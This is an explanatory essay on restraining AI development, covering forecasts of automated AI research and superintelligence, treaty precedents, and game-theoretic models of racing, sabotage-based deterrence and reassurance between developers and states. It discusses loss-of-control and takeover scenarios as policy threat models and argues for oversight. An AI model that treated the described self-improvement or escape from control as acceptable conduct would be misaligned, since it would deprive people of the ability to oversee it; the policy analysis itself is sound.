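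A ban on training stronger models would still let people keep the ones they use. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that ChatGPT could go on working exactly as it does today. A patient whose doctor used AI to read scans would keep that service, though better versions would arrive later or not at all. Dependence is a much greater obstacle once people rely on the dangerous model itself, because restraint then means taking it away. Acting late is therefore harder politically as well as technically.

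For now, American opinion is moving towards restraint. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how fears about uncontrolled agents merged with popular anger about data centres in the summer of 2026. The resulting coalition included both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson. This counts against the idea that support for AI automatically grows as more people use it, although opinion could turn again if AI brought large medical or economic benefits.

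A disaster could also change the politics quickly. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, describe a hypothetical AI incident to Shapira. It leaves 93 million people without power for a month, two million die, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then negotiate directly. The Harrises add that the technology to verify such a deal with confidence does not exist today. Leaders can change their minds in a week, but inspection equipment takes much longer to develop, and a deal cannot recover model weights that have already spread.

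International obstacles also vary in how hard they are to overcome. A government that refuses inspections can later accept them, as the US and the Soviet Union did for nuclear sites despite distrusting each other. A war between the US and China would be much harder to overcome, because it would end the talks and give both armies a reason to want stronger AI. Restraint would also be harder if leading AI work spread to more countries, since each would have to agree.

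### Signs that the window is still open

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. More than three years later, chip production is still concentrated, most computing power is in large data centres, and governments could impose limits if they agreed to. Anyone who warned in 2023 that governments would soon lose the chance to impose limits was wrong, and people who heard that warning have some reason to discount the next one.

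A limit on training compute would also have become less effective in the years since the letter. In the MIRI data, the compute needed to score 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, just below GPT-4's score, fell by about 8.6× a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150× in total. If governments had capped training at GPT-4's level of compute and research had continued as it did, a developer could have matched GPT-4 by the end of that period with less than a hundredth of the permitted amount. This did no great harm because GPT-4 was not dangerous enough, but the same fall would matter a great deal for a model that was.

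Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects more broadly that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that less sweeping remedies are usually enough. Its authors claim no special knowledge of AI, but have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. Their experience is a good reason to ask for a specific account of how things could go wrong. Barnett gives one, and some parts of it are easy to check, such as how many companies make advanced chips and how many chips are in small clusters.

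Barnett says that nobody knows how far hardware could spread before governments lost the ability to restrain AI, or how to tell in advance whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it. No such point has been visible since 2023, but that is only weak evidence that none has been passed, and equally weak evidence that one is near.

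Barnett concludes that governments should act early, starting with steps that would not halt AI development. He wants them to find existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. He also wants them to keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, make companies report what their models can do, protect whistleblowers, and begin exchanging information with rivals. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank with high hopes for AI, reach a similar view in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They warn that slowing AI could delay new cures, but favour preparations that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

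Chips that report their location and protection for whistleblowers probably fit that description. Controls on chip-making equipment are harder to judge, because they keep production concentrated for now but also give China a stronger reason to build its own industry, which other governments would find much more difficult to track.

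## How long the window might last

Finding the world's AI chips and agreeing on inspections would take years, and governments may not have many. The deadline for restraint is when governments can no longer enforce it, which could come before superintelligence exists. Most forecasts of AI progress give dates for other events, such as when AI research will run largely without people or when superintelligence will exist.

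Suppose a laboratory finishes a model that can do most AI research by itself but could not overthrow anyone, and somebody steals it. Governments would then have to find every small cluster running a stolen copy. If those copies needed two more years of research to produce a superintelligence, a government that planned to act just before superintelligence arrived would be almost two years too late. Barnett thinks developers might be especially tempted to train such a model, because the danger of automated research is easier to overlook than the danger of a model that can do harm directly.

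Governments could also lose the ability to enforce restraint before anyone automates research, if chips spread too widely or a war ended cooperation. They could keep it longer if the laboratory that automated research guarded its model well and let inspectors monitor the computers running it. Nobody can measure how close governments are to losing this ability. The available measurements track what models can do and how much they speed up research, so they are better evidence of how close automation and superintelligence are.

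### Longer tasks and higher scores

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at 10-fold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

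The assumed pace makes a large difference. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over seven doublings from 12 hours. Models would reach the 2,000-hour mark in mid-2030 at the old pace and in spring 2028 at the new one.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show where it would fail. At the faster pace, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year. Lee adds that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas real work often depends on other people and has goals that change.

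The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on one scale, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one of them. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch AI puts the growth of the leading models at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* equates five points, as a rule of thumb, with one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months on Epoch AI's figure and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's.

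AI progress has almost certainly sped up since 2023. Epoch AI found strong evidence of this in three of the four measures it examined, and the best explanation was the arrival of models that reason before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fitted each measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

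Anthropic's scores are rising at 1.9 times their earlier pace, a much larger acceleration than OpenAI's. Naam thinks much of this came from catching up with rivals, which fits Zvi's observation that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now level on the index. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he says the unreleased models that METR saw rule that out. If he is right, the people deciding whether to restrain AI are using figures that omit the most important models.

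### AI at work in the laboratories

Success rates on real research tasks are better evidence about automation than benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks its researchers gave to agents between March and October. The estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

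People still supplied most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers in pre-training said people came up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

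Naam uses the laboratories' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. At an 80% success rate, agents at Google could handle tasks of only about nine minutes. Those at OpenAI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for unclear and impossible tasks. Converting the models' index scores into time horizons would give roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than one would expect from the benchmarks.

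This is the best evidence against very short forecasts, because it comes from the work that AI would have to take over. It is much weaker evidence against acceleration, since an unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time at a task that takes a researcher three hours, and she needs 15 minutes to check the result. She checks every time and does the task herself 54% of the time, so she spends an average of 112 minutes instead of 180. An agent working without her would need to be far more reliable.

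It would also need better judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who had written those papers rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and both left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. The experiment covered only two cases, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But the agents' own reviews had found many of the same faults as the experts did, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats, which more time or money probably wouldn't have changed.

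METR also tested AI agents on a task with a clearer measure of success, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. With up to $10,000 per run, the two best agents gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that even the best agent was more cost-effective than a person only for budgets of up to $3,300. The tests date from July 2026, so they also predate the current models.

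Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are much higher. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. To avoid relying on self-reports, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and calculated that each researcher's output must have more than doubled, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

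A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If a researcher spends half her time on work that an agent makes 12 times faster and the other half waiting for experiments, she gets only about 1.8 times as much done.

### Whether the feedback would speed up or fade

Economists measure the balance between faster research and harder improvements with a number, *r*. If researchers double the total effort ever put into AI software, the software's quality doubles *r* times. Quality means how much developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power.

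Suppose AI supplies all the research effort. For software quality to double, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last. This ratio is about 0.82 for *r* = 1.4, so progress accelerates, and about 1.35 for *r* = 0.7, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

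The table gives the time for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if the first takes four months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 17.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 1.6 years |

Nobody knows *r* precisely enough to choose a row. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. Ten doublings would take ten months at the highest value and about 6,000 years at the lowest, though the second figure is not a real forecast, because growth in computing power would bring improvements much sooner. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has good records, but chess software may be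 a poor guide to language models. *r* would also fall as software approached its limits, so even an accelerating loop would eventually slow.

The need for experiments could slow progress sooner, because experiments require chips and better software doesn't add to the supply. Suppose research depends equally on AI labour and computing power, so that doubling the labour alone raises the pace by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. With *r* = 1.4 and a fixed stock of chips, each doubling would then take about 1.16 times as long as the last (1.64/1.41), so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Better software might offset part of this by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

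Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees computing power as a possible constraint that could matter more as others ease. This constraint does not seem overwhelming yet. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people, according to iXBT. They would hardly have offered computing power to keep agents that a chip shortage had made nearly useless. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But Zvi reports that METR changed its mind about particular obstacles several times, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

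In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's report two months later does not contradict them. A company can double its pace because AI helps its staff, then stay at that pace for years. A loop is self-sustaining only if each gain brings the next at least as quickly as the last one came, without more people or chips.

### The forecasts and their conditions

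Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. METR's report and recent results in mathematics and computer science influenced him. He argued in a lecture that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning saw the same surge. BetaKit reports that he also said machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, so the surge may not carry over. His own record makes him more worried, because his most obvious past mistake, in a
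 remark Zvi quotes, was to expect slower progress.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's data on automated research. According to Zvi, he found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, but OpenAI says it met its previous target, an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

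The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its fast version, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. The group has since revised its forecasts. Judging by the pace of research, Zvi thinks METR's report puts events several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looks instead at what an agent can finish alone, and calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

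Other forecasts allow more time. In May 2023, Hinton predicted that machines would overtake people in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. In July 2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming that it arrives this century.

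| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 by November 2027 | Development does not slow |
| Todd | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by end of 2027 | The trend in Anthropic's data continues |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | End of 2027 | A fast scenario from 2025, since revised |
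| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| Hinton | AI overtakes people | 2028 to 2043 | Made in 2023, with little confidence |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | Must pass set tests, including assembling a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI | Median 2050 | Given that AGI arrives before 2100 |

Different definitions explain some of the spread. The institute's panel considered AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than running a laboratory's experiments. But Christiano's superintelligence would also meet that standard, or very nearly, so he and the typical panel member do disagree about how fast AI will advance. The panel answered before the autumn's releases and reports, and participants in the institute's 2022 tournament had underestimated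 AI progress. Those are reasons to expect AGI before 2050, but they do not make it likely next year.

These forecasts can limit how long restraint might last, though none gives a date for its end. If Barnett is right that restraint is nearly impossible to recover once somebody has trained a dangerous model, it will usually fail by the time superintelligence arrives. Christiano's estimate would then imply a chance of about one in three or higher of losing restraint within a year, unless something slows development first.

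### Subtracting the time that action takes

Usable time is the time until restraint fails minus the time needed to negotiate an agreement and build the means to verify it. If restraint will fail in five years and these preparations take four, governments have one year to decide. Past treaties give a rough idea of how long the preparations take.

The United States and the Soviet Union presented their first drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965. States signed it in 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employed inspectors, but it agreed the standard terms for their work under the treaty only in 1971. Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, they discovered that Iraq, which had joined the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency did not adopt stronger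 rules until 1997.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took far longer. A working group in Geneva began work in 1980, negotiators finished the text in 1992, and the convention came into force in April 1997. It lets inspectors into private chemical plants as well as military sites, and any member can request an inspection of another at short notice. Governments did not finish destroying their declared stockpiles until 2023.

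Negotiations on the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began in December 1986. Governments signed it nine months later, and it came into force in January 1989. They had a head start from a general convention they had agreed on in 1985. A few companies made most of the chemicals, as a few now make most AI chips, and the chemical companies could develop substitutes. The protocol relied on governments to report their own production, so nobody had to build an inspectorate.

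Each of these periods runs from the start of negotiations to the treaty's entry into force. The table subtracts each period from four guesses about when restraint will fail. A negative result means governments should have started negotiating that many years ago.

| Precedent | Years needed | Restraint fails in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 17.9 |
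| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 4.6 | −3.6 | −1.6 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17.1 | −16.1 | −14.1 | −7.1 | 2.9 |

On Christiano's estimate, there is at least a one-in-three chance that it is already too late for a treaty, even at the pace of the fastest of the three. If restraint lasted until 2050, the institute's median date for AGI, governments could take as long as they did over chemical weapons and still have about six years left. A limit on AI training would probably need inspections more like those for chemical weapons than the self-reporting of the Montreal Protocol, so the Protocol, the shortest of the three precedents, is also the least comparable.

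All three treaties took so long partly because governments were in no great hurry, but they can move fast. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took under two weeks to settle the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it was in force by October. However, they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its borders. AI training is harder to detect from outside, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

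Governments would also have to notice the problem before they could start, and they may notice it late. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that were still unreleased when METR published its findings in November. A government that judged the pace by products on sale could be several months behind, a delay that would matter far more if the window lasts one year than if it lasts 20.

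Some of the preparation can happen before there is an agreement. If negotiations took two years and inspection equipment took three, doing both at once would take three years instead of five. This is one reason Barnett wants governments to pay for research on chip monitoring now. The research is needed because existing devices are prototypes that could not yet withstand a determined state.

He also describes a last resort that needs no new devices. States could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power. This could begin at large data centres within weeks of a political decision, but it would not affect hidden chips. It would also shut down every hospital system and business that ran on the disconnected chips, so leaders would probably agree to it only in an emergency.

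## Why companies and states race, and when restraint can hold

Leaders who fear losing control of AI may still refuse to slow down if they expect a rival to carry on. Whether that makes sense for them depends on how much they would gain by winning, how dangerous racing is, and what the rival will probably do. A simple game with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

### A race between two developers

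Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. They get 50 each if both hold back or both race. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Racing leaves less time for safety work, so the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both hold back, 25% if one races and 40% if both do. In a catastrophe, the prize is destroyed and each developer loses a further L, in the same units.

A developer's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus L times the chance of catastrophe. For example, a developer that races alone expects 0.75 × 90 − 0.25L.

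| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 47.5 − 0.05L | 7.5 − 0.25L |
| Race | 67.5 − 0.25L | 30 − 0.4L |

If L is 0, each developer expects more from racing than from holding back, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect 30 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing becomes less attractive as L rises. The gain from racing is 20 − 0.2L if the rival holds back, which falls to zero when L reaches 100. If the rival races too, the gain is 22.5 − 0.15L, which falls to zero at 150. Between 100 and 150, each developer prefers to do whatever the other does. This situation is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Above 150, holding back is better even if the rival races.

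Two developers who want the same prize can therefore be playing different games because they disagree about the danger. Their probability estimates matter as much as L does. Suppose a developer thinks that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing the whole prize (L = 1,000), but that each probability is only a tenth of the figure above. It expects 62.75 from racing alone and 44.75 from mutual restraint, so it again faces a prisoner's dilemma. This developer already believes that extinction would be terrible, so arguing that point would achieve little.

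In a stag hunt, doubt about whether the rival will hold back can be enough to start a race. When L is 120, holding back is worth 4 more than racing if the rival holds back, and 4.5 less if the rival races. A developer should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 53% likely to do the same. This threshold is 75% when L is 110 and 16% when L is 140.

Each additional competitor makes it harder to be confident that all the others will hold back. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%. With ten rivals, it is 35%.

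The table also leaves out everybody who is not a developer. A company's owners can lose at most their investment and their lives, but a catastrophe could kill billions of people who had no share in the prize. If the owners count only their own losses and put L at 50, they will race. Fines and lawsuits can make a company take ordinary accidents more seriously, but they can't be enforced after human extinction.

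### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. In practice, developers can skip some precautions and keep others, but the model treats safety as a single number. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

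Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But each of *n* equally matched teams already has a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the added risk of disaster lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which means a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose one fifth, which means 80%.

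The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these risks when µ is 1:

| What teams know about capabilities | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners, because a larger field then makes a weak, reckless winner less likely. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks.

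This result complicates the case for governments monitoring each other's AI programmes. But teams in the model cannot make agreements, and agreements require some way to check compliance. Ideally, inspectors would learn whether a rival was keeping its promise without learning how close it was to a breakthrough.

The model probably overstates the temptation to race in one respect, because it treats a disaster as the loss of the prize and nothing worse. This is like setting L to 0 in the two-developer game. At maximum enmity, a team in the model minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Few people would consider a rival's victory as bad as human extinction, although some Cold War slogans expressed nearly that view.

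### Whether the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma

A government can change companies' incentives to race by making restraint compulsory for all of them, but no authority can do the same for governments. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is therefore more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

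Carlsmith argues that people are too quick to assume a prisoner's dilemma between states. In his example, a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. If the competitor is not, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and a better position in the world might not be worth that. But if each side expects the other to cheat, they can still end up in a race that both wanted to avoid.

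*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion while accepting two assumptions made by people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. A well-informed state should therefore prefer that nobody builds it.

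They illustrate this with a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing so, which supports their claim that verification need not be perfect. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and in the two-developer game with L at 120, the required confidence was 53%. On this argument, racing is unattractive to a state that believes in both the military advantage and the danger, but a state that believes only in the advantage still has good reason to race.

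Carlsmith points out that such a state makes matters worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players at least want a deal. In the two-developer game, a player that saw no chance of catastrophe would expect 50 from either mutual racing or mutual restraint, so it would give up nothing to get an agreement. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

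The evidence on whether China is racing to build superintelligence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there first. They add that the US has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which a government wholly committed to a race would hardly do. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Alibaba's plan is not national policy, though public statements would not reveal a secret programme. Still, if American officials wrongly assume that China is racing, they could give it a reason to start.

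Inequality between the players can also prevent restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states with different chances of winning and a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause because it is likely to win anyway and has more to fear from an accident, while the state behind sees the pause as its best chance to overtake. The US could be such a leader, since it has far more AI computing power than China. However, if both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest.

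Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving in that direction. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The open letters and opinion polls they cite are weak evidence of what the leaders of the US and China believe.

### Slowing down alone

One country could race now and slow down later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room for extra safety work at the critical moment. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". It requires no agreement with rivals, but the slowdown can last only as long as the lead, and if every developer is racing to get ahead, any lead may be small. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also relies on China not attacking first and on the US government choosing to use its lead for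 safety. Theft of the newest model could also end the lead early.

A developer could also drop out of the race and continue to publish safety research. Having one fewer racer would help a little, but the remaining racers would still decide what happened.

Restraint could last longer if many countries took part. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling computing power could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He doubts that this could last for decades, because secret research would make any hidden chips steadily more useful. He also expects trouble over how to resume development. An international body would struggle to judge whether a new American system was safe without seeing how it worked, and the US would worry that Chinese staff might pass on what they saw.

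### Deterring a dash by threatening sabotage

Governments that cannot agree to hold back might still do so for fear of sabotage by their rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by covertly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Each state knows this, so none tries. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make them more open to scrutiny.

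One large advantage of the proposal over a treaty is that the rivals don't have to agree about the danger of losing control. China could have reason to stop an American superintelligence even if it were sure the Americans could control it, because it might fear how they would use it.

It also requires each side to notice a dash in time and be able to stop it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. If spies detect seven out of ten dashes early enough and sabotage stops seven out of ten of those, just over half of all dashes still succeed. Detection could be hard, because a laboratory can finish a model without releasing it and a software breakthrough might not require a new data centre. States would also have to agree on what counts as a dash, which could be difficult because ordinary commercial research already speeds up later research.

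*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites past sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but they are poor guides to how the US and China would act. Germany was already at war with the countries that attacked its programme, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and North Korea built its bombs anyway. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, when there would also be the least time to think.

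Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI makes data centres very hard to hack and spies easier to catch, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. Carlsmith also considers the arrangement dangerously unstable, but thinks it may have a role because it could arise without anyone organising it. It seems more useful as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one, since it would give each side some protection if the other threw out the inspectors.

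### Reassuring a rival

Besides using threats to make racing less likely to succeed, countries can reassure each other so that losing is less frightening. Suppose that in the two-developer game a lone racer got 70 and the other developer 30, instead of 90 and 10. Racing would stop being the better choice at an L of 25 against a rival that held back, and 50 against one that raced, down from 100 and 150. A much smaller fear of catastrophe would be enough to make countries hold back if they trusted the winner to share the benefits and leave them alone.

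*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US might earn such trust, with the aim of making other countries less likely to attack it before it obtains powerful AI. Restraint here means not using that AI to threaten another country's survival, even if the US could. The US could promise this publicly, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for its models' behaviour, or try to make it technically impossible to use its AI to threaten their survival.

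These promises are hard to believe. A government that intended to dominate its rivals would make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough, when a damaged reputation might no longer matter. An honest government might also change its mind, or lose an election to people who never meant to keep the promise. Patell and Guest accept that the US probably couldn't fully reassure a rival that was certain the US was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it.

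Real rivals are less certain, which makes partial reassurance worthwhile. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that such power is possible, a 50% chance that the US would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the US would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If American promises halved the chance that the US would use the power this way, the overall threat would fall to about 6%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. If China were already sure that the power was possible and that the US would get it, the same promises would lower the threat from 50% but still leave it at 25%. Reassurance is therefore likely to work better early, while it is still unclear who would win.

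### Technologies people have delayed or given up

Sceptics often say that nobody can hold back a useful technology. History contains several counterexamples, but none of them resembles AI very closely.

| Technology | What happened | How it resembles AI | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining DNA from different species | Biologists suspended some experiments in 1974, and US safety rules followed in 1976 | The researchers themselves feared an accident | Few laboratories, little money at stake, and most of the work soon resumed |
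| Cloning people and editing embryos | Many countries ban both; no one has confirmed a cloned baby, but a Chinese scientist announced edited babies in 2018 and went to prison | Small teams could do it in secret | Little profit or military value |
| Biological weapons | The US gave them up in 1969 and a treaty banned them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | Ordinary-looking laboratories can hide dangerous work | The US had nuclear weapons and did not need them |
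| Nuclear weapons | Kennedy feared that up to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s; nine have them now | A military prize that depends on scarce materials | The leading powers had already built them |
| Missile defences | A 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet systems until the US withdrew in 2002 | Each side feared the other's breakthrough | Satellites could see the radars, and the defences might not have worked |
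| Blinding laser weapons | Governments agreed on a ban in 1995, before armies had adopted them | The ban came early | Armies could easily do without them |

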